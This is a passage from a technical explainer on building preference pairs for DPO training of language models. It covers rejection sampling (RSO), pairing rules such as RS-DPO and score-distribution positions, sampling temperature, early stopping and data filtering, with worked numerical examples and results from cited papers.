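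Prompt difficulty also matters. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each of about 61,000 prompts and treated prompts with a low average reward model score as difficult. They made DPO pairs from five samples per prompt and compared the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2. For an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had only been through SFT, training on the hardest quarter of the prompts raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 24.2%, while training on the same number of easier prompts raised it to 29.5%. For Llama 3.1 Instruct, a stronger model of the same size, hard and easier prompts worked about equally well (34.3% and 34.8%).

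Training the Tulu model on only the easiest 30% of prompts gave a win rate of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.4% for the full set and 33.5% for a random 30%. Xiao and colleagues also tested other shares on this benchmark and found that 30% did best, so the result probably overstates the benefit of the method. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the easiest 30% beat the full set by only 1.3 points. Better answers to the hard prompts did not help. Choosing the best of 20 samples instead of five slightly lowered the win rate, and using chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter model gave no gain in one version and a loss of eight points in another.

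The average score is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. It does seem to track difficulty, since it matched GPT-4o's difficulty ratings in more than 85% of the cases checked. Both benchmarks consist of general instructions, however, and a developer who wants better performance on hard problems has more reason to keep hard prompts.

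### RSO: sampling from an estimate of the best policy

Liu and colleagues gave the first systematic treatment of which responses to compare, with a method called Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO). They argue that because DPO is meant to estimate the optimal policy, π*, the training pairs should come from π* itself, whereas human preference data usually comes from a mixture of other models. The Bradley-Terry formula holds for any pair of responses, so with unlimited data covering every response, DPO would reach the same policy wherever the pairs came from. With limited data, it makes sense to compare responses that the final policy is likely to give, because this uses the data more efficiently.

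Nobody can sample from π* before training it, but the derivation of DPO shows how it relates to the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Rejection sampling is an old statistical technique that uses such a relation to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another. The developer draws a response from π₀ and accepts it with probability π*(y|x) / ( M · π₀(y|x) ), where M is the smallest constant that keeps this value at or below 1 for every response. By the formula above, π*/π₀ equals exp(r/β)/Z, so M is the largest value this can take, exp(r_max/β)/Z. Dividing one by the other cancels Z:

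probability of acceptance = exp( ( r(x, y) − r_max ) / β )

RSO samples 64 responses from the SFT model and takes the highest score among them as r_max. For each response, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the response if the number is below that response's acceptance probability. It then removes the accepted responses, finds the new r_max among the rest and makes another pass, stopping once it has accepted eight responses. Every pass accepts at least one, because the highest-scoring response left always has an acceptance probability of 1.

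For example, suppose eight candidates score −1.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.2. The table gives their acceptance probabilities in the first pass for three values of β. The last column gives the probabilities in the second pass at β = 0.5 if the first pass accepted only the top response.

| Score | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 | β = 0.5, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | already accepted |
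| 1.5 | below 0.001 | 0.247 | 0.869 | 1 |
| 1.1 | below 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.803 | 0.449 |
| 0.9 | below 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.771 | 0.301 |
| 0.6 | below 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.726 | 0.165 |
| 0.4 | below 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.698 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.657 | 0.061 |
| −1.2 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.005 |

At β = 0.5, the first pass accepts 1.5 responses on average, and 57% of the time it accepts only the top one. As β approaches zero, each pass accepts only the best remaining response, so RSO keeps the eight highest-scoring responses and relies entirely on the reward model. When β is very large, RSO accepts almost everything, and the result is an ordinary random sample from the SFT model. A developer with an accurate reward model can therefore use a smaller β. Liu and colleagues tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summarisation, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate. This is weak evidence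 for that setting, because the judge was the same reward model that had scored and labelled the responses.

### What RSO gained

RSO was the third system in the earlier comparison between human pairs and the model's own responses. The table gives the full results, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward model labelled eight responses per prompt for both plain SFT sampling and RSO.

| Task | Source of pairs | Win rate, automatic judge | Picked as best by raters | Average rating |
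|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Human pairs | 67.7% | 21% | 3.84 |
| Summarisation | SFT samples | 69.0% | 10% | 3.74 |
| Summarisation | RSO | 71.9% | 48% | 4.02 |
| Dialogue | Human pairs | 24.0% | 15% | 3.04 |
| Dialogue | SFT samples | 39.6% | 22% | 3.21 |
| Dialogue | RSO | 41.0% | 31% | 3.37 |

RSO came first on every measure. Rejection sampling helped most in summarisation, where raters liked plain SFT samples less than human pairs. In dialogue, it added only 1.4 points to the automatic judge's win rate.

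RSO started with 64 candidates instead of eight. To check whether this explained the result, Liu and colleagues trained on all 64 summaries, paired at random and labelled by the reward model. The win rate rose only from 68.5% to 68.8%. When they ran the 64 as a knockout tournament, which adds comparisons between winners, the win rate reached 71.1%, close to RSO's 71.9%. Extra samples therefore helped when the pairs concentrated on high-scoring responses, and rejection sampling did only slightly better than a tournament. RSO's advantage over human pairs in summarisation also shrank with a larger policy. With 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million, RSO scored 86.0% and human pairs 85.0%, although the gap in dialogue was still wide, at 70.3% to 52.8%.

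For each prompt, RSO needs 64 generated responses and 67 calls to the reward model, compared with eight responses and seven calls for a tournament among eight samples. Sampling and scoring took less than 10% of total training time, because they happen only once and can run in parallel. The share would be higher for a model that writes much longer responses.

### Why the quality of the candidates matters

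Two theoretical papers from 2025 help to explain why high-scoring candidates are useful. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how one DPO update changes the probability of a response. The change is roughly proportional to

(true win rate − win rate implied by the policy) × how often the response appears in the data

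A response's true win rate and the win rate implied by the policy are both averages over the responses it is paired with. The update to the response is proportional to the gap between them. At the first step, every implied win rate is 0.5, so a response that truly wins 88% of its comparisons has a gap of 0.38. Once the policy implies a win rate of 80%, the gap falls to 0.08. A mediocre response becomes more probable if the rest of the pool is poor and less probable if the rest is good. Under this formula, a response that never appears in the data gets no update.

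Real language models don't follow the formula exactly, because they share parameters between responses. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the update hardly affected unrelated responses but raised the probability of one similar in meaning to the chosen response.

In a simplified model of best-of-n sampling, where each response is a single number and the policy is a normal distribution, comparing the best of several samples with one ordinary sample gave a stronger training signal when the policy was far from the target. The benefit was much less clear close to the target. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a policy trained on a public dataset with the chosen responses replaced by the model's own highest-scoring samples beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second stage with fresh samples, it beat the original policy 58.6% of the time,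 but it had also had more training.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that DPO converges to when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, and C is the best. If the chosen response is the better of two samples, it is A, B or C with probabilities 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. If the rejected response is a separate sample from the reference model and β is 1, DPO converges to exactly these probabilities, so the policy learns to imitate the chosen responses. With β at 0.1, the same data would raise C's probability to about 0.95. However small β is, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities cannot make a good response more likely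 if it never appears among the chosen ones.

In experiments by Pan and colleagues, better chosen responses consistently improved the policy, while the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. This may be because, under the formula, changing π_l where chosen responses are rare barely affects the ratio where they are common. Pairs made from one set of samples violate the formula's independence assumption, so it is only a rough guide for them.

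### The policy's own responses or another model's

If the chosen responses matter most, the policy's own samples are a useful source only when some of them are good. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* tested this by training each of three models twice from the same starting point, once on other models' responses and once on its own. The same preference model labelled both datasets, so the differences in results do not come from using different labellers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

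| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on other models' responses | After DPO on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr after SFT, 7 billion | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models' responses, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own and Phi-2 got slightly worse. After Zephyr had trained on the other models' responses, a second round on its own responses added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on more of the other models' data. The paper's explanation is that a policy first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. A simpler explanation is that a weak model seldom writes anything worth imitating, which also fits the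 earlier result from *CroCo* that a model's own responses beat those of a smaller model.

The theoretical case for on-policy sampling is stronger if the developer can repeat it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a method that samples only from the starting policy can need exponentially more data than one that samples again after each update.

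A developer who already has preference pairs written by other models can use a reward model to decide which to keep. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) had the policy write one new response to each prompt before every pass through the data. They dropped a pair if the reward model scored the new response above the pair's chosen response. This removes examples that would teach the policy to write worse than it already does. The method outperformed plain DPO in tests with small models.

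Rejected responses can also come from a smaller model than the one being trained. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. The chosen responses were always correct solutions by GPT-4o, and the rejected responses were failed solutions by either the model being trained or a smaller one. Rejected responses from smaller models gave better results in all 18 combinations tested, and generating them took between 0.9% and 50.1% of the computation needed with the original full-size model. For a 14-billion-parameter model, replacing all of its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter model raised the share of generated solutions that passed the tests from 59.7% to 63.3%.

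Cai and colleagues attribute this to how probable the rejected responses are under the reference model. A strong model's failures often share most of their text with a correct solution, so lowering their probability teaches the model little. To test this, they chose among eight failures from the same small model. Choosing improbable failures gave 63.1%, and choosing probable ones gave 61.9%. Failures paired with the wrong prompt still worked better than gibberish of the same length, so part of the benefit does not depend on the specific mistake.

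The formula from Pan and colleagues allows for both these results and the apparently conflicting finding that rejected responses matter little, because near misses make π_l high where π_w is high, which pushes their ratio towards 1. It is less clear that the method would work with a reward model. In these experiments, the chosen responses came from a stronger teacher, and automatic tests guaranteed that they were right and the rejected ones wrong. For ordinary conversation, pairing responses from different authors could teach the policy to copy one author's style rather than to give better answers.

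### How many responses, and at what temperature

More samples raise the best score, but by less and less. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of four samples is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean. The best of eight is 1.4 above, the best of 16 is 1.8 and the best of 64 is 2.3. Going from four samples to 64 requires 16 times as much generation and scoring, but only slightly more than doubles the gain. The very highest scores are also more likely to be errors by the reward model.

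The right number of samples also depends on how the developer will form pairs. Four or five are enough to find a better and a worse response for most prompts. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selects responses at set distances from the average score, so the developer needs enough samples to estimate the average and the spread.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, while a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Many developers also exclude unlikely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, for instance, the model samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

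Raising the sampling temperature makes responses more varied but also produces more bad ones. If the temperature is too low, the responses can be nearly identical, leaving nothing to compare. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) tested this with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Lowering the temperature improved the trained policy at first, because the rejected responses became harder to tell from the chosen ones. Below about 0.9, the responses were too similar and training got worse. The threshold varied between models, so a developer should read a few dozen sets of samples before generating the full dataset.

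Published sampling settings differ. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* used a temperature of 1.0 with a top-p of 0.95, Xiao and colleagues used 0.8, and Liu and colleagues used 0.7 and sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens. At any temperature other than 1, the samples don't quite come from the policy whose probabilities enter the DPO loss. For example, RSO's candidates came from a sharpened version of the SFT model, although its derivation assumes they come from the SFT model itself.

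### Stopping early

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes computation on prompts where all the responses are about equally good, or where an excellent one appears early. An adaptive rule determines after each response whether to draw another. The developer sets a penalty per sample, c, in the same units as the reward, and the rule is designed to maximise the best score minus c times the number of samples.

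If the distribution of scores is known, the solution is to keep sampling while the expected improvement in the best score is greater than c. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1, close to the eight scores above, and c is 0.1. When the best score so far is 1.1, another sample improves it by 0.23 on average, so it is worth continuing. The expected improvement is 0.12 at a best score of 1.5 and 0.03 at 2.2. It falls to 0.1 at about 1.6, so the developer should stop on reaching that score.

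In practice, the distribution of scores is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates its mean and spread from at least three samples and updates the estimate after each new one. It then uses a precomputed table to look up the value of continuing to sample, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. Sampling stops early when the scores vary little or the best score is far above the average.

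With c at 0.1 and a limit of 32 samples, stopping early used an average of 7.8 responses per prompt for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on AlpacaEval 2. The selected responses won 33.5% of comparisons, against 36.0% when the reward model chose from all 32. A weaker 3-billion-parameter model needed 14.5 samples, and its win rate was 1.5 points lower than with all 32. Stopping early therefore saved half to three quarters of the samples with a small loss of quality. Sampling one response at a time is slow, but in a test on mathematics, sampling in batches of four was 2.3 times as fast and raised the average number of samples only from 15.8 to 17.2.

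Wan and colleagues also used the rule to make DPO pairs from mathematics problems over seven rounds. Accuracy was similar to that with a fixed 16 samples per prompt, and the average number of samples fell as the policy became more consistent. But the adaptive method had an advantage in this comparison, because its scores included a bonus or penalty depending on whether the final answer was correct, while the fixed method used only the reward model's scores. The rule also accounts only for the quality of the best response, although a DPO pair needs a worse response too.

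## Turning scores into chosen and rejected pairs

Once the reward model has scored a prompt's responses, the developer decides which ones to pair. Standard DPO ignores the size of the reward gap, so that size can affect training only through the choice of pairs. People are more likely to agree with the label when the gap is wide, but the two responses may differ so obviously that the policy learns little from them. A narrow gap gives a subtler comparison with a less reliable label.

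### The common rules applied to eight scores

The eight scores in the earlier example were −1.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.2. They can form 28 different pairs.

| Rule | Pairs | Reward gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | 1 | 3.4 |
| Highest against a random other response | 1 | 0.7 to 3.4, average 1.7 |
| Random pairs, using each response once | 4 | 0.2 to 3.4, average 1.2 |
| Every pair with a gap above 1.05 | 14 | 1.1 to 3.4 |
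| One standard deviation above the mean against one below | 1 | 1.4 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean against two below | 1 | 3.4 |

For the last two rules, the developer calculates the mean (0.7) and standard deviation (0.95) of the prompt's scores and takes the response closest to each target score. With only eight responses, the ones closest to two standard deviations above and below the mean are the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The two rules choose different pairs only when there are many more responses.

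Random pairing can produce a gap as small as 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then prefer the "chosen" response only 55% of the time. A gap threshold avoids such pairs and yields more data per prompt, but the pairs overlap heavily. The response scoring −1.2 is rejected in seven of the 14 pairs, and five of the eight responses are chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

### RS-DPO: keeping every pair above a threshold

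Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from an SFT model and examined all 120 pairs. They kept a pair, with y₁ as chosen and y₂ as rejected, if

σ( ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / τ ) > η

Here η is the threshold and τ is a scaling factor unrelated to the sampling temperature. When τ is 1, the left-hand side is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer y₁. Setting η to 0.85 then keeps the pairs where the reward model predicts at least 85% agreement with the label. "RS" stands for rejection sampling, but the rule has no random acceptance step, unlike RSO.

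The condition is equivalent to requiring a gap above τ · log(η / (1 − η)). With τ = 1, η values of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 require gaps above 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20, which would keep 10, 7 and 3 of the 28 pairs in the example. The plain gap threshold of 1.05 corresponds to an η of about 0.74.

Khaki and colleagues trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The table gives the win rate on 300 questions from the original AlpacaEval, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the score out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. GPT-4 judged both.

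| Pairing rule | Pairs | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | none | 60.2% | 5.12 |
| Highest against random | 10,300 | 70.0% | 5.07 |
| Highest against lowest | 10,300 | 72.5% | 5.34 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 73.8% | 5.44 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 74.2% | 5.49 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 79.7% | 5.36 |

On AlpacaEval, the two stricter thresholds beat pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one by less than the standard error. The loosest threshold did much better on AlpacaEval but worse on MT-Bench. On prompts from another dataset, WebGPT, lowering the threshold η from 0.85 to 0.80 with the same reward model reduced the AlpacaEval win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. A looser threshold also means more training, because each pass covers more pairs. When Khaki and colleagues reduced their data to an average of one pair per prompt,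 RS-DPO still scored higher on MT-Bench.

Another of their runs gives an idea of how much these results vary by chance. With η at 0.85 and τ at 0.8, the required gap is again 1.39 and the dataset of 63,796 pairs is almost identical to the one in the last row, but the win rate was 77.3% instead of 79.7%.

The same threshold can also keep very different numbers of pairs with different reward models. On WebGPT prompts, an η of 0.85 kept 11,458 pairs with one reward model and 33,755 with another of the same size that was trained on more data. A developer who changes the reward model therefore needs to check the distribution of gaps again before setting η.

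### Choosing positions in the score distribution

RS-DPO takes more pairs from each prompt, whereas *Finding the Sweet Spot* studies which single pair is best when there are many samples. It used four models, two versions each of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). One version was trained only with SFT on public conversations, and the other was the developer's Instruct model. Each model generated up to 200 responses per prompt, and a public reward model, ArmoRM, scored them.

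The first experiment followed the usual rule of choosing the highest-scoring response and rejecting the lowest. Under this rule, taking more samples did not reliably improve any of the four models. For Llama 3 Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers, rose from 45.2% with five samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Mistral Instruct also improved slightly before declining. The SFT version of Llama fluctuated without improving, and the SFT version of Mistral got worse.

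The main experiment took seven points from each prompt's 200 scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Training each model separately on all 21 possible pairings of these points produced 84 policies. Pairing two standard deviations above the mean with two below usually worked best. It gave Llama 3 Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 percentage points more than the usual rule with five samples and 5 more than with 200. Pairing two standard deviations above the mean with one above, a small gap between two good responses, gave only 34.63%. No pairing left a model worse than it had been before DPO.

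A further run with 400 samples shows how much the exact position matters for Llama 3 Instruct.

| Rejected response | Win rate, highest score chosen | Win rate, two standard deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
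| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% | not applicable |

When the chosen response was the one with the highest score, rejected responses that scored anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. Results were worse when the rejected response was either the lowest-scoring one or a high-scoring one.

Few developers have the budget for hundreds of samples per prompt, so *Finding the Sweet Spot* proposes a simpler rule. The rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five random samples, and the chosen response is the highest-scoring of all the samples. The paper treats the lowest of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, however, the lowest of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it falls two or more below about 11% of the time. The paper's formula for extreme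 scores, √(2 log n) standard deviations from the mean, gives 1.8 for five samples, but it is accurate only when n, the number of samples, is large.

The rule can still work, because the table shows little difference between rejecting at one and at two standard deviations below the mean. In the paper's tests, increasing the number of samples from five to 200 improved all four models, although Llama 3 Instruct got slightly worse after 100.

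The size of the gain is less certain. *Finding the Sweet Spot* copied the set-up of Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who reported 48.2% for the same model with five samples and the usual rule, 3 points above the rerun in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. The 49.1% from 400 samples is 0.9 points higher than their figure, with 80 times as many samples. On Arena-Hard, the gain was 2.1 points. The evidence for sampling hundreds of responses is much weaker than the evidence against using the lowest-scoring of them as the rejected one.

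### Why the lowest score can mislead

A reward model's score reflects both the quality of the response and the model's error. Choosing the lowest-scoring of many responses therefore selects for both low quality and large errors that lower the score. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1. On average, error then accounts for 36% of a score's distance from the mean, or about 0.4 points for the lowest of five responses and 1.0 for the lowest of 200. If the reward model occasionally makes a very large error, error accounts for a larger share of the distance at the extremes, because large errors are then more common than equally large differences in quality.

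Errors may not be the whole explanation. The lowest-scoring of hundreds of responses may really be terrible, perhaps cut off or in the wrong language, and learning to avoid it would not help the policy choose between two reasonable answers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* attributes the problem to overfitting, because the pairs with the widest gaps produced the lowest training loss but not the best policies. Its mathematical argument does not settle the cause, because it replaces the implicit reward gap in the standard DPO loss with the reward model's gap.

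Reward model errors should affect the highest scores as well as the lowest, yet choosing the highest of 400 responses lowered performance by at most 1.6 points when the rejected response was reasonable. This makes it more likely that the lowest-scoring responses are too easy to reject, though the distribution of scores may also be lopsided. A developer can check by reading some of the lowest-scoring responses, since misjudged answers look quite different from broken ones.

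### Minimum scores and matched lengths: LLM-jp-4

Developers usually combine a pairing rule with filters on the resulting pairs. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete recent recipe, used for a family of open Japanese models. The scorer is an LLM judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, rather than a reward model trained on people's choices. It grades the four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 1 to 10, except on one set of safety prompts, where it grades safety from 1 to 5.

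The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Whole-number grades often tie, so the recipe picks one chosen response at random from those sharing the top grade and up to two rejected responses from those sharing the bottom grade. The resulting pairs must pass these filters:

| Filter | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Highest grade | above 6 out of 10 | above 3 out of 5 |
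| Highest minus lowest grade | at least 2 | at least 1 |
| Longer response's length ÷ shorter response's length | at most 1.5 | at most 1.5 |

Suppose four responses receive helpfulness grades of 9, 8, 6 and 6. The first response's grade is far enough above the last two to form a pair with each. If the first response is 500 tokens long and the last two are 400 and 300, the length ratios are 1.25 and 1.67, and only the first pair is close enough in length to keep. Grades of 6, 5, 4 and 3 would produce no pairs, because even the best response is not good enough to imitate. Grades of 9, 8, 8 and 8 would also produce none, because the best response is only one point above the others.

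The minimum grade is easy to apply here because the judge uses a fixed scale. It cannot be applied directly to a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose scores are comparable only within a prompt. A developer with such a model can use the minimum gap unchanged, but would have to read samples to check whether any minimum score identifies good responses across prompts.

The length filter guards against scorers that favour longer answers. If the chosen responses are usually much longer, the policy can lower its loss by writing more. Limiting the length ratio to 1.5 removes the most lopsided pairs but still allows every chosen response to be 40% longer than the rejected one. Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the finished dataset would reveal such a bias.

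Each model was trained on its own responses, so the team built two datasets, with 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Prompts answered with long reasoning often yielded fewer pairs. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model produced 5,000 pairs when it reasoned briefly and 874 when it reasoned at length, perhaps because its four answers were then more often equally good. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues report results for the finished models but don't compare training with and without the filters, so the thresholds are an example of current practice and have not been shown to be the best values.

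### Filtering preference data that already exists

A reward model can also check existing preference labels. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used one to score both responses in every pair of five public DPO datasets. In four of the datasets, the response marked as chosen had the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth, a code dataset, had fewer disagreements. Some disagreements must be the reward model's errors, and others involve nearly identical responses. A second reward model gave broadly similar results.

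They then built a new dataset from all five. The first version kept only pairs whose prompt was well written and not very easy, and whose chosen response outscored the rejected one. The chosen response's score also had to be above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for code. This left 170,000 pairs. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks when trained on these pairs, compared with 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. The model trained on the new dataset was worse at code and at following precise instructions than the one trained on TuluDPO.

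The filters had removed a disproportionate number of reasoning problems and requests for information. Djuhera and colleagues put back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts. The average rose to 56.0, and the final dataset beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested while being 30% smaller. A developer who filters by score should count the remaining pairs in each task category, since a filter that looks neutral can remove most of the examples of one skill.

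### Large gaps or small ones

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of a large-gap rule. They rank the pairs in an existing dataset by implicit reward gap and keep the 10% with the smallest gaps, arguing that these pairs are the hardest and that the model learns the most from them. The theoretical argument is that the DPO update gives more weight to pairs with smaller implicit reward gaps, with a weight of 0.5 at a gap of zero and 0.12 at a gap of 2.

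The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, which scored 2.6% before DPO.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The selected 10% matched or beat the full dataset, but a random 10% came close, so most of the saving comes from redundancy in the datasets. Choosing pairs with small gaps beat random selection by about 1 point each time, a consistent but small difference on a test of 805 questions.

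The two gaps measure different things, which resolves part of the conflict with the earlier results. A reward model's gap indicates how reliable the label is, while an implicit reward gap, when it comes from the policy in training, indicates how much of the preference the policy has already learned. A useful pair would have a large gap under the reward model and a small implicit gap.

A small reward gap means a doubtful label when a developer creates pairs from scores, because the score alone determines which response is chosen. The datasets used by Qi and colleagues already had labels from people or other automatic systems, so a small gap there does not weaken the label in the same way.

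The two selection methods still conflict, however, over pairs where a model's scores contradict the label. Qi and colleagues calculated the implicit rewards with a separate model already trained with DPO, not with the policy in training, so the gap works like one from another reward model. They also ranked the gaps by signed value, so pairs where this model scored the rejected response higher have negative gaps and come first. If its scores contradicted the labels as often as those of the reward model in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, the entire selected 10% would consist of such pairs, which Djuhera and colleagues deliberately removed. Both selections improved on the full data in most tests, so the contradicted labels are evidently not all mistakes. The benefit may also depend on the task, because Qi and colleagues measured conversation while most of the 14 benchmarks have correct answers.

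Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, derive a rule that combines both kinds of gap. They start from the change in the policy's parameters that would most quickly raise the average usefulness of its responses to a particular user. They then calculate how far a DPO update on a given pair moves the parameters in that direction. If the two responses affect the parameters about equally strongly and in unrelated ways, the improvement is roughly proportional to

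σ(−z) · ( q₁ − q₂ )

where q₁ and q₂ are the usefulness of the chosen and rejected responses and z is the implicit reward gap. At the start of training, z is zero for every pair, so the rule selects the highest against the lowest. Later it favours pairs that the policy still gets wrong. In the eight-score example, suppose the scores measure usefulness and the policy already separates the top and bottom responses with an implicit gap of 3. That pair's value is 0.05 × 3.4, or 0.16. If the policy wrongly ranks the response scoring 0.9 above the one scoring 2.2, with an implicit gap of −0.5, the value of that pair is 0.62 × 1.3, or 0.81. The second pair is then the better choice, even though its reward gap is less than half as large.

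They tested the rule by training Llama 2 to write reviews, headlines and abstracts in the style of 50 users. They measured usefulness as the word overlap between a response and the text the user had written. Selecting pairs only by implicit reward gave an average overlap of 0.354 across four tasks, selecting only by the usefulness gap gave 0.395, and the full rule gave 0.399. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing a large gap in usefulness. The experiment favoured large gaps because each prompt had only ten candidates and because overlap with a real text is a direct measurement, so an extreme value could not be a reward model's mistake. The test also used the same kind of overlap as the selection, so the improvement may be less general than it looks.

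### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

All of these rules need scores or labels first. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) consider a developer who can generate many responses but pay for only n comparisons. They treat choosing the pairs as a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans which measurements to take.

Their method looks at how each comparison would help to pin down the policy's parameters. For every possible pair, the developer calculates how the implicit reward gap changes with each parameter. Averaging the products of these changes over the planned comparisons gives a matrix Σ, which records how much the plan would reveal about each direction in which the parameters could move. A second matrix, I, records how strongly each direction affects the policy's responses. Han, Goyal and Ma prove that the trained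 policy's shortfall from the best policy, measured by the KL-penalised objective, is proportional to

trace( I · Σ⁻¹ ) / n

up to constant factors, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ over the directions that comparisons can reveal. The best plan makes the trace as small as possible. It spends comparisons where the policy is sensitive and the other pairs would reveal little. The exact matrices depend on the unknown best policy, but the reference model gives a good approximation if the two are close.

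When the three responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1, dividing the comparisons equally among the three possible pairs gives a trace of 0.62. Comparing only A with B and A with C gives 0.74, so the developer would need about 19% more labels for the same accuracy. If the developer leaves C out altogether, they cannot determine how it ranks, however many labels they collect.

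In simulations with 16 responses per prompt, the method reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with an earlier design method and by about 60% compared with a one-batch version of another. Favouring responses that the reference model was likely to give did badly because the comparisons were repetitive. With real language models, the method beat arbitrary selection when choosing 175 pairs of film reviews for GPT-2-large and when choosing half or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Both models are small, and the theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

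A developer who already has a reward model can easily score every response, so they have less need to limit the number of labels. The method is more useful earlier, when people compare responses to create the reward model's training data.

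## Training on the pairs, once or in rounds

At the start of DPO, the policy is a copy of the reference model. The training program takes a batch of pairs, usually 32 or 64, calculates how each parameter affects the loss on that batch, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass uses every pair once.

### What one step does

For a pair whose implicit reward gap (chosen minus rejected) is z, the gradient of the DPO loss is

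gradient = −β · σ(−z) · ( ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) )

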